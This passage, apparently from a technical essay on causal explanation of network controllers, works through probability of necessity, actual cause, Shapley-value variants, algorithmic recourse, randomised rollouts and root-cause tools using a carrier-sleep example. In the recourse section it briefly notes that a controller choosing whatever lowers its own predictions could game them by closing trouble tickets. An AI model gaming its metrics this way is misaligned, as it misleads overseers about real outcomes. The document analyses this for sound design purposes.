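Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this number the *probability of necessity* (PN), the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen. They proved how far the data can narrow it down when there is no confounding, as in the example once the engineer looks only at high-load hours. With x for asleep, y for a violation, and x′ and y′ for their opposites:

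max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x) ≤ PN ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y′|x′)] / P(y|x)

The lower limit is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 50%, and the upper limit is 0.4 / 0.4 = 100%. Tightening these limits requires a further assumption. The most useful one is *monotonicity*, which here means that waking a carrier never causes a violation. This rules out the third row of the table, so only model A remains and the answer is exactly 50%.

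Monotonicity is plausible for a second carrier, since extra capacity seldom slows a cell down. It could still fail if some phones moved to the second carrier and got a weaker signal there. The true figure would then be above 50%, because some of the violations with the carrier awake would belong to hours that would have had none with it asleep. Fewer hours would have a violation either way, so sleep would have to account for more of the violations that occurred while the carrier was asleep.

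The lower limit also equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the first percentage divided by the second. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when the relative risk is above 2, because the harm is then more likely than not to be due to the defendant's action. In the example the relative risk is exactly 2, so by that standard the customer just fails to prove the case from the log, although the operator can't prove the opposite.

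Real controllers usually choose between more than two settings, and operators may grade delay as good, fair or poor. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives bounds for graded outcomes, and *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) does so for causes and outcomes with many possible values.

### Why experiments don't settle the number

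A randomised trial measures how often violations occur with the carrier asleep and with it awake, and models A and B give the same rate for each group. A million more hours would make the 40% and 20% more precise but would leave the range at 50% to 100%. As Wang and colleagues explain, the answer depends on how an hour's two possible outcomes are related, and nobody can observe both because the carrier is either asleep or awake in that hour.

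If there was hidden confounding, a trial can still help when combined with the log. Suppose a trial on similar cells found that 16% of busy hours have a violation when the carrier is always awake. That would be 80 of the 500 busy hours in the log. The 400 hours when the carrier was awake already contain 80 violations, so the 100 hours when it was asleep would have had none if it had been awake. Sleep would then have been necessary for all 40 violations in those hours, and the answer in the customer's case would be certain. If the trial found 24%, as in the surge story, the probability that sleep was necessary could be anything from 0% to 100%. The 16% is an extreme case, and sampling error would make the result less certain in practice, but Pearl uses results of this kind to argue that counterfactuals are not just speculation.

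More detail about the hour itself can also narrow the range, but using it requires a stronger assumption. Suppose engineers believe that delay in milliseconds is 30, plus 20 at high load, plus 15 if the carrier is asleep, plus a background term, and that the limit is 60. If the delay in the slow hour was 72, the background term was 72 − 65 = 7. With the carrier awake, the delay would have been 57, which is within the limit. If the delay had been 80, waking the carrier would have reduced it only to 65, still over the limit. These answers are definite, but they depend on sleep adding the same 15 milliseconds in every busy hour, which engineers cannot confirm from any log.

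Some statisticians think such questions are best avoided. Pearl discusses an objection by Philip Dawid, who doubts that it makes sense to give a joint probability to two outcomes that nobody can observe together. The engineer can accept this objection and still choose a rule, because the interventional figures are enough to decide when carriers should sleep. The counterfactual is harder to avoid if the operator has to decide whether to compensate this customer for this hour.

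### Actual cause

The probability of necessity relies on the *but-for test*, under which the sleeping carrier caused the violation only if the violation would not have happened without it. This test fails when two causes are each sufficient on their own. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a base station and severs its only fibre link, and either fault alone would have taken the site off the air. Without either one of the faults, the other would still have taken the site down, so according to the but-for test neither caused the outage.

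Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause* that copes with such cases. A set of events X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model with given background conditions, if:

1. both X = x and the outcome really happened;
2. with some of the other variables held at suitable values, changing X would have prevented the outcome;
3. no smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

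Deciding which values are suitable is difficult. Halpern and Pearl allow values that the variables didn't actually have, provided the outcome would still occur under those values, or any subset of them, if X stayed as it was. An engineer may therefore suppose that the fibre is intact. The site would then fail with the power cut and work without it, so the power cut is a cause. By the same reasoning, the fibre cut is also a cause.

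When testing for a cause, *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) allows other variables to be held fixed only at the values they actually had. Suppose a site loses both its fibre and its power, and either fault alone would have taken it down. Restoring the power while the fibre is still cut would not save the site, so the power cut is not a cause by itself. Restoring both would save it, so the cause is the pair of faults, and each fault is part of that cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) reaches the same result for a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist, and assigns each a responsibility of one half.

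Halpern's version is probably more useful for an outage report because it distinguishes the storm, in which the operator would have had to prevent both failures to keep the site on the air, from a case in which the site had a backup link and went down only when both links failed. With the backup link, each failure is a cause by itself, and preventing either one would have kept the site on the air.

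Which event caused an outage can depend on which happened first. Suppose a controller wrongly shuts a site down at 2:00 and the power fails at 2:05. At 2:10 the site is off, as it would have been without the controller's mistake. Most engineers would still blame the controller. Under Halpern's definition the mistake is also a cause, but only if the model includes a variable for whether the power failure took down a working site. The site was already off when the power failed, so the engineer holds that variable at "no". With that value fixed, the site would have been up if the controller had left it alone. Without the variable, the model treats the shutdown and the power failure alike.

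Whether something counts as an actual cause therefore depends on the model. Halpern and Pearl consider this a strength, because it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better. But an operator and its supplier could each pick variables that put the blame on the other, so it is better for them to agree on a model before anything goes wrong.

### What the data cannot check

A log can sometimes show that a graph is wrong. Suppose an engineer believed that load affects delay only by changing whether the carrier sleeps. Load should then make no difference to the violation rate among hours when the carrier is asleep. In the log, the rate for those hours rises from 4% at low load to 40% at high load, so that graph is wrong. The graph in the running example has an arrow between every pair of variables, which makes it compatible with any log, so its good fit is no evidence that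 it is correct.

Pearl points out that a causal assumption can't be verified on its own without an experiment, and that collecting more data doesn't make the result less sensitive to that assumption. The main assumptions behind the 22%, the 11% and the 50% could each fail in a real network.

| Assumption | How it could fail | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but load affects both sleep and delay | Surges upset the forecast and slow the cell | A randomised trial |
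| Sleep does not change the cell's load | Some phones move to a neighbouring cell | A trial that measures load before and after |
| Sleep in one cell does not affect delay in another | The neighbour becomes crowded | A trial on whole groups of cells |
| "Asleep" always means the same thing | In some hours the carrier sleeps for only ten minutes | A more detailed log |
| Changing the sleep rule leaves the function for delay alone | Another controller reacts to the new rule | A trial of the new rule |
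| Waking a carrier never causes a violation | Some phones get a weaker signal | A trial can disprove it but not prove it |

The 22% violation rate is especially unreliable when neighbouring cells are crowded, because the log comes from nights when only some of the carriers were asleep. If every cell in a district slept its second carrier at once, phones would have fewer carriers to move to, and violations could be well above 22%.

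The graph also contains no loops, although high delay in one hour may lead the controller to wake the carrier in the next. Halpern and Pearl note that indexing variables by time generally removes such loops. Here, this hour's delay and the next hour's sleep become separate variables. But the earlier delay may then be a confounder, since slow hours tend to follow slow hours. An engineer analysing a controller that responds to delay should adjust for the previous hour's delay as well as for load.

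## Explaining the controller and explaining the network

A post-hoc explanation describes why the controller produced an output, while a causal model describes what an action does to the network, regardless of who or what chose it. People easily confuse the two because both attach numbers to the same variables. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) warns that explanation methods by default explain the model, not the world, and that presenting a model's internal patterns as facts about the world comes close to pseudo-science.

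*CAS* (2026) gives a formula for each target:

- explaining a prediction: f(x) − f_base
- explaining an effect: E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

f(x) is the model's prediction for a case x, and f_base is a reference prediction, such as the average. Y(a₁) is the outcome if somebody takes an action, Y(a₀) is the outcome if they don't, and E averages the difference over cases like x. For the slow hour in the running example, the prediction is 40 − 13.8 = 26.2 points above average. The effect of sleep at high load is 40 − 20 = 20 points, provided load is the only confounder.

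### Four questions an engineer asks

Suppose the sleep controller forecasts the next hour's load and lets the second carrier sleep if the forecast is below 30% of capacity. It forecast 22% for the slow hour, but the actual load was high.

| Question | Subject | Method | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the controller choose sleep? | Controller | Reading the rule, or a feature attribution or surrogate tree | It forecast a load of 22% |
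| What would have changed its choice? | Controller | Counterfactual explanation | A forecast of 30% or more |
| What does sleep do to delay? | Network | Causal model and a log, or a randomised trial | It raises violations from 11% to 22% |
| What caused this violation? | Network | Structural causal model and the facts of that hour | Sleep was necessary with a probability of 50% to 100% |

Questions about the controller are much easier to answer than questions about the network, because an engineer can rerun the software on altered inputs as often as necessary but cannot repeat the slow hour with the carrier active.

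The word "counterfactual" adds to the confusion because it appears in answers about both the controller and the network. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) argues that a counterfactual explanation is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, although people often claim it is. Such an explanation has no abduction step, so it doesn't use what happened in the slow hour to infer what else was happening in the network.

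### A model trained without load

Suppose the operator trains its violation predictor on a log that has no column for load. The model can learn only that violations occurred in 11.2% of hours with the carrier asleep and 16.4% of hours with it awake. For the customer's hour it predicts 11.2%, 2.6 points below the average of 13.8%, so SHAP gives the sleeping carrier a contribution of −2.6 points. SHAP has no other inputs to fill in, so every version gives the same number.

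This explanation is faithful to the model, which does lower its prediction when the carrier is asleep. A counterfactual explanation would be consistent with it, because changing the carrier to awake raises the prediction to 16.4%. But an engineer who took either explanation as advice would put more carriers to sleep. If every second carrier slept all the time, the model would predict 112 violations in 1,000 cell-hours. The estimate adjusted for load is 220, compared with 138 under the present controller.

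Testing the explanation for faithfulness would not reveal the problem. Testing the model's accuracy on new data would not reveal it either, as long as the controller kept making decisions the same way. The model is fine for estimating how many complaints to expect next month, but not for choosing what to do. A controller that used the model to choose the safer setting would always pick sleep. The explanation "because sleep lowers the predicted risk" would correctly explain the controller's choice, even though sleep actually raises the risk.

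*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues in SHAP's documentation, describes a similar case. It simulates a company that sells subscriptions, where sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who seem to have little need for the product. The model that predicts renewals has no data on need. Its SHAP values associate bigger discounts with fewer renewals, even though discounts slightly increase renewals in the simulation. The staff give discounts to the customers most likely to leave, much as the sleep controller mostly leaves carriers awake in the cells most likely to be slow.

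Adding load to the violation predictor corrects the sign of sleep's attribution, and SHAP then gives sleep 9.1 or 6.7 points. But the engineer needs causal knowledge to see that load is the missing variable. Adding a variable that sleep affects instead, such as the traffic the cell carried, could make the explanation more misleading.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

Researchers call Shapley values with independent filling "interventional", which makes them sound like estimates of how an action affects the network. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) justifies the name by distinguishing an object's real features from the numbers fed into the model. Inside the computer, those inputs cause the output, regardless of the causal relations outside it. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the distribution of the others,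 so the do-operator reduces to independent filling. This requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs cause the output.

Janzing and colleagues concluded that conditional filling is a mistake because it can give credit to unused inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland rejected independent filling because it produces implausible combinations of inputs.

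Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced the inputs that each method ranked highest with their average values. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more, so it was the better guide to the model. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug, which depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it spread credit among genes that tend to vary together.

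Spreading credit is sensible for a biologist who wants a shortlist of genes to test, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to decide about one carrier now. An attribution that is true to the data can also still be wrong about the effects of an action, as with the 6.7 points for sleep.

Interventional values have the opposite limitation. According to *FADO* (2026), they amount to assuming a "flat" causal graph, in which no input affects any other. This assumption is harmless when explaining the predictor, but it does not hold in the real network, where load affects sleep because the controller responds to load.

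### Shapley values that use causal order

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) added causal knowledge by changing the order in which the method reveals the inputs. Asymmetric Shapley values can average over only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, instead of over every order. This gives up the symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit for equally informative inputs.

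In the running example, load comes before sleep. Revealing high load raises the expected prediction from 13.8% to 24%, so load gets 10.2 points. Revealing that the carrier was asleep then raises it to 40%, so sleep gets 16 points. Those 16 points measure the difference between the slow hour and what the controller usually does at high load, which is a reasonable comparison for an engineer reviewing an unusual decision.

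Asymmetric Shapley values need only a partial order of the inputs. For a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, race and native country before the other inputs, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helped predict many of the later inputs.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, kept all the orders and changed how the method fills in missing inputs. They defined the value of a set S of known inputs as

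v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Setting an input by intervention changes its effects but not its causes. Putting the carrier to sleep leaves load alone, so the expected prediction is 22%. Setting load to high also changes what the controller does, so the expected prediction is 24%. The attributions are then:

- Sleep: ½ × [(22 − 13.8) + (40 − 24)] = 12.1 points
- Load: ½ × [(24 − 13.8) + (40 − 22)] = 14.1 points

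Load's total effect of 14.1 points is the sum of a direct effect of 17.1 points and an indirect effect of −3 points. The indirect effect is negative because high load usually makes the controller keep the carrier awake, which prevents some violations.

| Type of Shapley value | Sleep | Load | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 9.1 | 17.1 | The inputs cause the model's output |
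| Conditional | 6.7 | 19.5 | None |
| Asymmetric | 16.0 | 10.2 | At least a partial causal order of the inputs |
| Causal | 12.1 | 14.1 | A partial order, and whether inputs of equal rank share a hidden cause or affect one another |

Heskes and colleagues criticise asymmetric Shapley values as unstable. In one of their examples, two unrelated inputs each get an attribution of 0.25. Declaring that one comes before the other, even though neither affects the other, changes the attributions to 0 and 0.5. Their own method avoids this jump by averaging over the orders. They accept, though, that asymmetric causal Shapley values may be preferable when the order in time is clear, as it often is in a network log.

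None of the four methods gives the 20-point effect of sleep at high load. All four divide up a prediction, so each would give −2.6 if the model had been trained without load. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) points out that causal Shapley values, also known as do-Shapley values, can explain the real outcome instead. With sleep as the only variable to explain, its contribution becomes 22 − 13.8 = +8.2 points. This has the right sign, but calculating the 22% requires a record of load and a causal graph.

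Even this doesn't explain the single hour in the customer's complaint. Explaining that hour requires a counterfactual version of the method, which the 2025 paper leaves to future work. *FADO* mentions a 2026 version, but it requires a known structural causal model.

### Recourse through interventions

*Algorithmic recourse* means the actions a person can take to reverse an unfavourable automated decision, such as a refused loan. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations describe the circumstances a person needs to reach but not the actions that would bring them about. In their example, a bank lends to anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved. The nearest counterfactual explanation is that the applicant would have qualified with $30,000 in savings. But if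 people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 would also add $3,000 to savings, and the applicant would qualify. By the paper's measure, getting the raise takes about half as much effort as saving the extra $5,000.

Ignoring such knock-on effects can also produce advice that fails. Suppose a model raises an alert when either of two equal cells is more than 80% full, and the cells are at 88% and 76%. The nearest counterfactual explanation is that the alert would clear if the first cell were at 80%. If the engineer gets it there by handing phones over to the second cell, the second rises to 84% and the alert stays on. No division of the phones would clear it, because the two loads add up to 164 points and the two thresholds to only 160.

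Karimi and colleagues therefore work out what each intervention would change, then search for the set that requires the least effort. Their method needs the true causal graph and the structural equations, which is far more information than a partial order of the inputs, and they admit that both are rarely known.

Causal recourse can still change the prediction without improving the real outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) shows that this happens when a model relies on inputs that predict the outcome but don't cause it. For example, if a delay predictor uses the number of open trouble tickets, closing tickets would lower the predicted delay without reducing the delay customers experience. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) notes that ICR avoids this by intervening only on causes of the outcome.

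*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) goes further and designs the model and its recommendations together, to reduce the rewards for gaming the model. In a network, gaming can happen without anyone intending it, because a controller that chooses whatever action lowers its own predictions could also close the tickets.

### The argument that oversight needs causal explanation

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) makes the most ambitious case for causal models, arguing that explanation methods keep disagreeing because researchers have neglected the correct target, the causal model of the relevant system. Karimi states theorems that the true model is both sufficient and necessary for accurate and complete answers to six standard questions about AI. However, Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so the claim of necessity follows largely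 from the definition.

A network engineer overseeing an automated decision has to judge whether to let it stand, and to do that the engineer needs to know how the decision affects the network. Feature attributions don't provide this information, so the engineer needs a causal explanation.

The account of oversight is mostly right for a single flagged decision, but it is incomplete. An engineer should stop an action that exceeds the controller's permissions, even if its effects would be good. After a fault, the engineer may also have to decide whether to repair, retrain or restrict the controller.

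The engineer plausibly does need to know the effects, but it is possible to know an effect without being able to explain it. A randomised trial could show that sleep doubles violations even if no one understands how. If an action is easy to undo, the engineer can also reverse it and watch what happens. The argument therefore supports giving engineers causal evidence, but it supports causal explanation mainly for decisions unlike any the operator has tried, where the engineer has to reason from how the network works.

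Attributions sometimes match causal effects. In Dillon and colleagues' simulation, SHAP gets the effect of the economy right because the economy is independent of the other causes of renewal. In the running example, the output of a predictor that includes load falls by exactly 20 points when the engineer changes "asleep" to "awake", which is also the real effect at high load. But the engineer can't confirm this match from the predictor and needs a causal graph or a trial to do so.

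### Whether engineers already supply the causal knowledge

One objection is that engineers don't need a formal causal model because they already know how networks work. Anyone who knows that a sleeping carrier reduces capacity would be suspicious of the −2.6, so the explanation would have been useful because it helped them spot a bad model.

This reply works well for surprising results. When SHAP associated bug reports with more renewals, the business staff in Dillon and colleagues' scenario could explain that heavy users report more bugs and also tend to renew. But SHAP also associated advertising with more renewals, which looked reasonable even though advertising had no effect in the simulation. Engineers are likely to catch errors that contradict their expectations but miss those that agree with them.

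Engineers also need to know the size of an effect. The energy saved may be worth 2 extra violations per 100 hours in a quiet cell, but not 20 in a busy one. Engineers are unlikely to know these numbers from experience, especially if they no longer make such decisions themselves.

### Whether attributions are already causal

Another objection is that the argument puts the distinction in the wrong place, since attributions already describe causes. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* describes feature attribution as varying the inputs to study their causal effect on the output. Janzing and colleagues say much the same about interventional Shapley values. Dismissing these methods as mere correlation would therefore be unfair.

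But the effect they measure is on the model's output. In the model trained without load, changing "awake" to "asleep" causes the prediction to fall by 5.2 points, but does not cause violations in the network to fall. The objection corrects a common description of attributions but gives the engineer no extra information about delay.

### When the causal graph is wrong

A more serious objection is that a causal explanation built on a wrong graph may mislead engineers more than an ordinary attribution would, because it appears to answer their actual question. If someone draws the arrow from sleep to load instead of from load to sleep, the asymmetric value for sleep changes from +16 to −2.6, the same as in the model trained without load, and the causal value falls from 12.1 to 3.7. Heskes and colleagues themselves warn that people trust general-purpose explanation tools too much and overestimate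 how well they understand a system.

Having the right graph isn't enough for recourse. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that if an action affects other inputs, nobody can generally guarantee the result without the true equations, however much data they have. In their simulations, every method had the correct graph, but one assumed that all the relationships were linear. Only 54% of its recommendations worked in a test where some relationships were nonlinear, and only 19% worked in a simulated loan-approval system.

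In the same simulations, methods that allowed for uncertainty about the equations, or used average effects on similar people, gave recommendations that worked at least 89% of the time in every test. Many of the failures seem to have come from treating one guess at the equations as the truth. An operator could reduce them by showing engineers a range, such as 50% to 100% for the slow hour, together with the assumptions behind it.

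Even without a drawn graph, an engineer who reads an ordinary attribution as advice is making a causal assumption, probably without realising it. The assumption is a flat graph, in which no input affects another. Writing the graph down at least lets colleagues dispute it. But if the operator has little idea what affects what, it would do better to run a trial than to show its engineers a precise causal explanation.

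### What a model of the network leaves out

Even a perfect causal model of the network would not explain why the controller acted. Calculating the effect of sleep means deleting the function that represents the controller from the model, so the answer doesn't depend on how the controller works.

Suppose two controllers made identical decisions in all 1,000 cell-hours. One used measured load, while the other used the time of day, having learned when cells are usually quiet. Their logs would be the same, and so would every estimate of how sleep affects delay. But during a late-night festival, the first would keep the carriers awake and the second would put them to sleep.

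Karimi's position paper allows for this by treating questions about a model's workings as questions about a separate causal model. For a neural network, the variables in that causal model are the neural network's layers and outputs. Action influence models are meant to connect the two subjects by adding a learning agent's actions to a causal graph of its surroundings. But an engineer who only wants to tell the two sleep controllers apart can do so much more simply, by changing the time in their inputs and seeing which one changes its decision.

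## Building a causal model of a real network

The causal graph in the running example has three variables. A real mobile network has thousands of cells and records many KPIs for each, so the operator has to decide which variables to include and find out which affect which. The operator can use engineers' knowledge, algorithms that search the measurements for causal structure, and experiments.

### Where the arrows come from

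Engineers can draw many of the arrows in a causal graph using what they know about the equipment. Cloud applications often consist of many small programs, called microservices, that send each other requests, and software can draw many of the arrows for them because tracing tools record which service called which. Delay spreads in the opposite direction to the requests. If a web page calls a database, a slow database makes the page slow, so reversing the arrows in the call graph gives a causal graph of delay. In a mobile network, engineers could start from a map of which cells overlap and which base stations share a fibre link. Call graphs and network maps can miss common causes, though. For example, two services may compete for memory on the same server even if neither calls the other.

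Discovery algorithms look for the graph in the measurements. The best known is the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, or become independent when some set of other variables is held fixed.
3. If A and B have no line between them but both connect to C, and C was not in the set that made them independent, point both arrows into C.
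4. Orient as many of the remaining lines as possible without creating a loop or contradicting step 3.

For example, the size of a web page affects the number of packets, which affects the response time. Size and response time are correlated, but if the number of packets is the only connection between them, the correlation disappears among pages with the same number of packets. The algorithm then removes the line between size and response time.

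In the running example, the algorithm would keep all three lines but could not tell which way any of them points. An engineer would have to add that load affects sleep, not the reverse. Discovery also needs a lot of data, because each added variable doubles the number of possible sets of variables to hold fixed, and each test can go wrong. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, report that one method's discovery step failed on a set of fault recordings because it had more metrics than time points.

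### Randomised rollout

An operator can estimate the effect of a new rule without a causal graph if it chooses at random which cells get the rule first. Suppose it has 200 cells and picks 100 at random. The two groups should be similar in load, equipment and surges, including in factors that nobody recorded. The difference between their violation rates estimates the rule's average effect on a cell. If the operator instead started with its quietest cells to be cautious, load would again be a confounder.

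da Mata (2026), in *A Causal AI Framework for Enhanced Efficiency Towards Sustainable Wireless Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Lisbon, argues that randomised trials on live networks need complex and costly arrangements and may be unethical if they make customers' service worse. This is a strong objection to testing a risky rule, but a weak one to randomising the order of a rollout that the operator was going to carry out anyway.

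A bigger problem is interference in the statistical sense (not radio interference), where the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. When a cell's second carrier sleeps, some of its phones may crowd a neighbouring cell. Suppose a new rule makes second carriers sleep in busy hours. A cell's violation rate in those hours is 20%, plus 20 percentage points if its own second carrier is asleep, plus 10 points times the share of neighbours whose second carriers are asleep.

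| Share of cells with the new rule | Violations in cells with it | Violations in cells without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| 10% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% |
| All | 50% | – |

The trial measures an effect of 20 points whether 10% or 50% of cells have the rule. But extending the rule from no cells to all of them raises violations by 30 points. The engineer could spot the problem by checking the cells without the rule, where violations rise as the rollout expands.

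Interference can also make a useless rule look good. Suppose a load-balancing rule only pushes phones into neighbouring cells. Violations might fall from 20% to 15% in cells with the rule and rise to 25% in cells without it. The trial would show a 10-point improvement even though customers overall were no better off.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole districts, so that most cells have neighbours under the same rule, and to exclude border cells from the comparison. Randomising by district makes the estimate less precise, because 200 cells in ten districts provide only ten independent units. The operator could instead switch each district between the old and new rules on randomly chosen nights, provided the effects of one night don't last into the next.

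### Predicting the effect of a change from logs

Trials are slow, and operators want to know the likely effect of a change before they try it. Tariq, Zeitoun and colleagues built an early system for this, described in *Answering “What-If” Deployment and Configuration Questions with WISE* (2008). WISE predicts response times in a content distribution network, a set of data centres that serve web content from near the user.

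Tariq and colleagues learned WISE's causal graph from about 25 million Google search requests made on one day in June 2007. They specified in advance that no other variable caused the user's region or the time of the request. Most of the arrows the algorithm found were obvious, but one ran from region to the size of the results page, because page sizes differ between languages. To predict the effect of a change, WISE sets the changed variable to its new value and updates the variables it affects, in causal order, using past requests with similar values. It then estimates response time from the values of its direct causes.

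In July 2007, Google took a data centre in India out of service for maintenance and sent its users to Taiwan. For customers of one large Indian internet provider, the round trip to Google's front-end servers grew by about 135 milliseconds, but the delay between the front-end and back-end servers fell to 3 milliseconds because both were now in the same place. These opposing changes made the net effect on response time hard to work out by hand. WISE's predicted distribution of response times differed from the real one by at most 9 percentage points, so if it predicted that 60% of requests would finish within a certain time, the true share was between 51% and 69%.

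This is good evidence because the change happened on a live network. But it is a single event, and WISE already had data on connections between these customers and Taiwan. WISE also made no prediction for about 2% of requests. *Causal study of Network Performance* (Hours, Biersack and Loiseau, 2014) later used causal graphs to predict the performance of TCP, the protocol that manages most data transfers on the internet.

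Past measurements are a poor guide when a controller's own choices influenced them. A video-streaming controller requests small pieces of video when the connection is poor. TCP starts each transfer slowly, so a small piece may arrive before the connection reaches full speed, and the logged speed understates what the connection could carry. An engineer who replays that log to test a controller that requests larger pieces will get results that are too pessimistic. A mobile operator has a similar problem if its log records only the traffic each cell carried, because that traffic falls when a carrier sleeps.

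*Veritas* (Bothra, Gao and colleagues, 2022) estimates the hidden capacity of the connection by combining a simple model of TCP with a hidden Markov model, which describes how an unobserved quantity changes over time. It uses the size and download time of each piece of video, and the state of TCP when the download began, to produce several plausible histories of the connection's capacity. This is the abduction step of a counterfactual. Veritas then replays the video session with a different controller under each history, which gives a range of answers.

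Bothra and colleagues tested Veritas by emulating connections whose true capacity they knew. When they asked what would happen if the controller could choose from higher video qualities, ordinary replay predicted that viewers would spend a median of about 6.7% of the session waiting. Veritas correctly predicted almost no waiting, but it slightly overestimated picture quality in this test because small downloads are compatible with a wide range of capacities.

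*CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) requires data from a randomised trial but no model of TCP. If the trial assigns controllers to viewers at random, the hidden network conditions should have the same distribution for every controller. CausalSim trains a neural network to estimate those conditions without the estimates revealing which controller was in use. It then predicts what would have happened under the same conditions with another controller.

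Alomar and colleagues tested CausalSim on more than ten months of data, covering over 230,000 sessions, from Puffer, a public streaming service that assigns controllers at random. They hid one controller's data and predicted its performance from the others' data. CausalSim's error in predicting the share of time video stalled was at most 28%, compared with 49–68% for a simulator built by experts and 29–187% for ordinary machine learning.

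CausalSim's developers then used it to adjust an existing controller and deployed the new version on Puffer. It stalled 30% less than a standard competitor, whereas the expert simulator had predicted that it would stall 34% more. An operator who trusted the expert simulator would probably have rejected the improvement.

Bothra and colleagues object to methods that need randomised trials, because trials can harm live users and may leave out options such as a larger buffer. This is a fair point, but their own method, Veritas, depends on its model of TCP instead, and they did not test it on real viewers. CausalSim has stronger evidence, and an operator that already runs trials could use it to evaluate many new rules from one trial, as long as network conditions don't change too much.

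### Tracing a fault to its source

Other systems, such as Sage (Gan, Liang et al., 2021), which is built for microservices, try to find where a fault began. Sage builds its graph from records of which service called which, and trains a neural network to learn how delay passes from one service to the next. When the application becomes too slow, Sage runs a but-for test in the learned model. It sets one service's measurements to normal values and estimates whether the delay would have stayed within the limit. If so, it identifies that service as the cause.

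Gan and colleagues ran Sage on their own servers and on 84 machines rented from Google. They overloaded randomly chosen services and introduced software bugs, and Sage found the right service in over 93% of cases. For bugs, Sage only had to name the right service. Two earlier systems that used the PC algorithm did worse, which Gan and colleagues attribute to errors in the graphs the algorithm produced. When half the services lacked detailed monitoring, Sage's accuracy stayed at 94%, while the accuracy of Seer, a system trained on labelled faults, fell to 34%. These are good results, but the traffic was artificial, and most of Sage's errors came from several faults occurring at once, which also happens in real outages.

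Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, divide the blame for an extreme measurement among the variables that led to it. They first score how unusual the measurement x is:

S(x) = −log P(τ(X) ≥ τ(x))

Here τ is any measure of how extreme a value is, so S is large when values at least that extreme are rare. The method then replaces the background term of one variable in the structural causal model with random draws from its normal range and calculates how much less likely the extreme measurement becomes. Each variable's contribution is the average of this result over every order in which the terms can be replaced, as with Shapley values, and the contributions add up to S(x).

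Suppose delay is extreme only when a fibre link is failing and the cell is crowded. The link is failing in 1 hour in 100 and, independently, the cell is crowded in 1 hour in 10. Both happen together in 1 hour in 1,000, so the score is ln 1,000 = 6.9. The fibre failure contributes ln 100 = 4.6 and the crowding ln 10 = 2.3. The fibre failure accounts for two thirds of the score because it is rarer, although extreme delay requires both.

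The method therefore measures how unusual each part's behaviour was. If a sleep controller follows a fixed rule based only on load, it has no varying background term, so the method assigns it zero contribution even if the rule is poor. The method could help an engineer find a broken link, but it would not show that the controller's normal policy was causing complaints.

Budhathoki and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and extreme river flows, and illustrated it with an invented shopping website. The method requires a known graph without loops, and its equations must allow the background terms to be recovered from the measurements. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, add that it relies on these equations in extreme conditions, where there is little data to fit them. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers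 under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) notes that the method also assumes the fault lies in a variable, not in the link between two variables, and extends it to cover both. A software update might cause a link fault by making delay rise twice as fast with load.

### Work on mobile networks

Most of these systems come from cloud computing and video streaming, and there is less evidence from mobile networks. In *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders*, Arana-Catania, Sonee and Khan (2025) review the field and complain that most explanation methods concern correlation. They also point out that network companies, legal authorities and customers need different explanations. For reinforcement-learning controllers, they suggest describing behaviour as progress through a series of sub-goals. A sleep controller's sub-goals might be to move phones to the first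 carrier, shut down the second and keep delay under the limit. This would make a long sequence of actions easier to follow, but an engineer would still need separate evidence about what each action did to the network.

da Mata's thesis uses data from live 4G and 5G networks. It grades base stations from A to D on how efficiently they use energy and radio spectrum, and uses Shapley values to find factors associated with a poor grade. It then moves from association to causal inference, and estimates that better network quality, meaning less radio interference, makes a station up to 14% more likely to get an A.

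The thesis describes two ways to adjust for confounders when nobody has run a trial. Both use the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the recorded confounders. The first, matching, pairs each treated case with an untreated case that has a similar score. The second, weighting, counts each case in inverse proportion to the probability of the treatment it received. The earlier calculation used weighting to get from 56 violations to 220.

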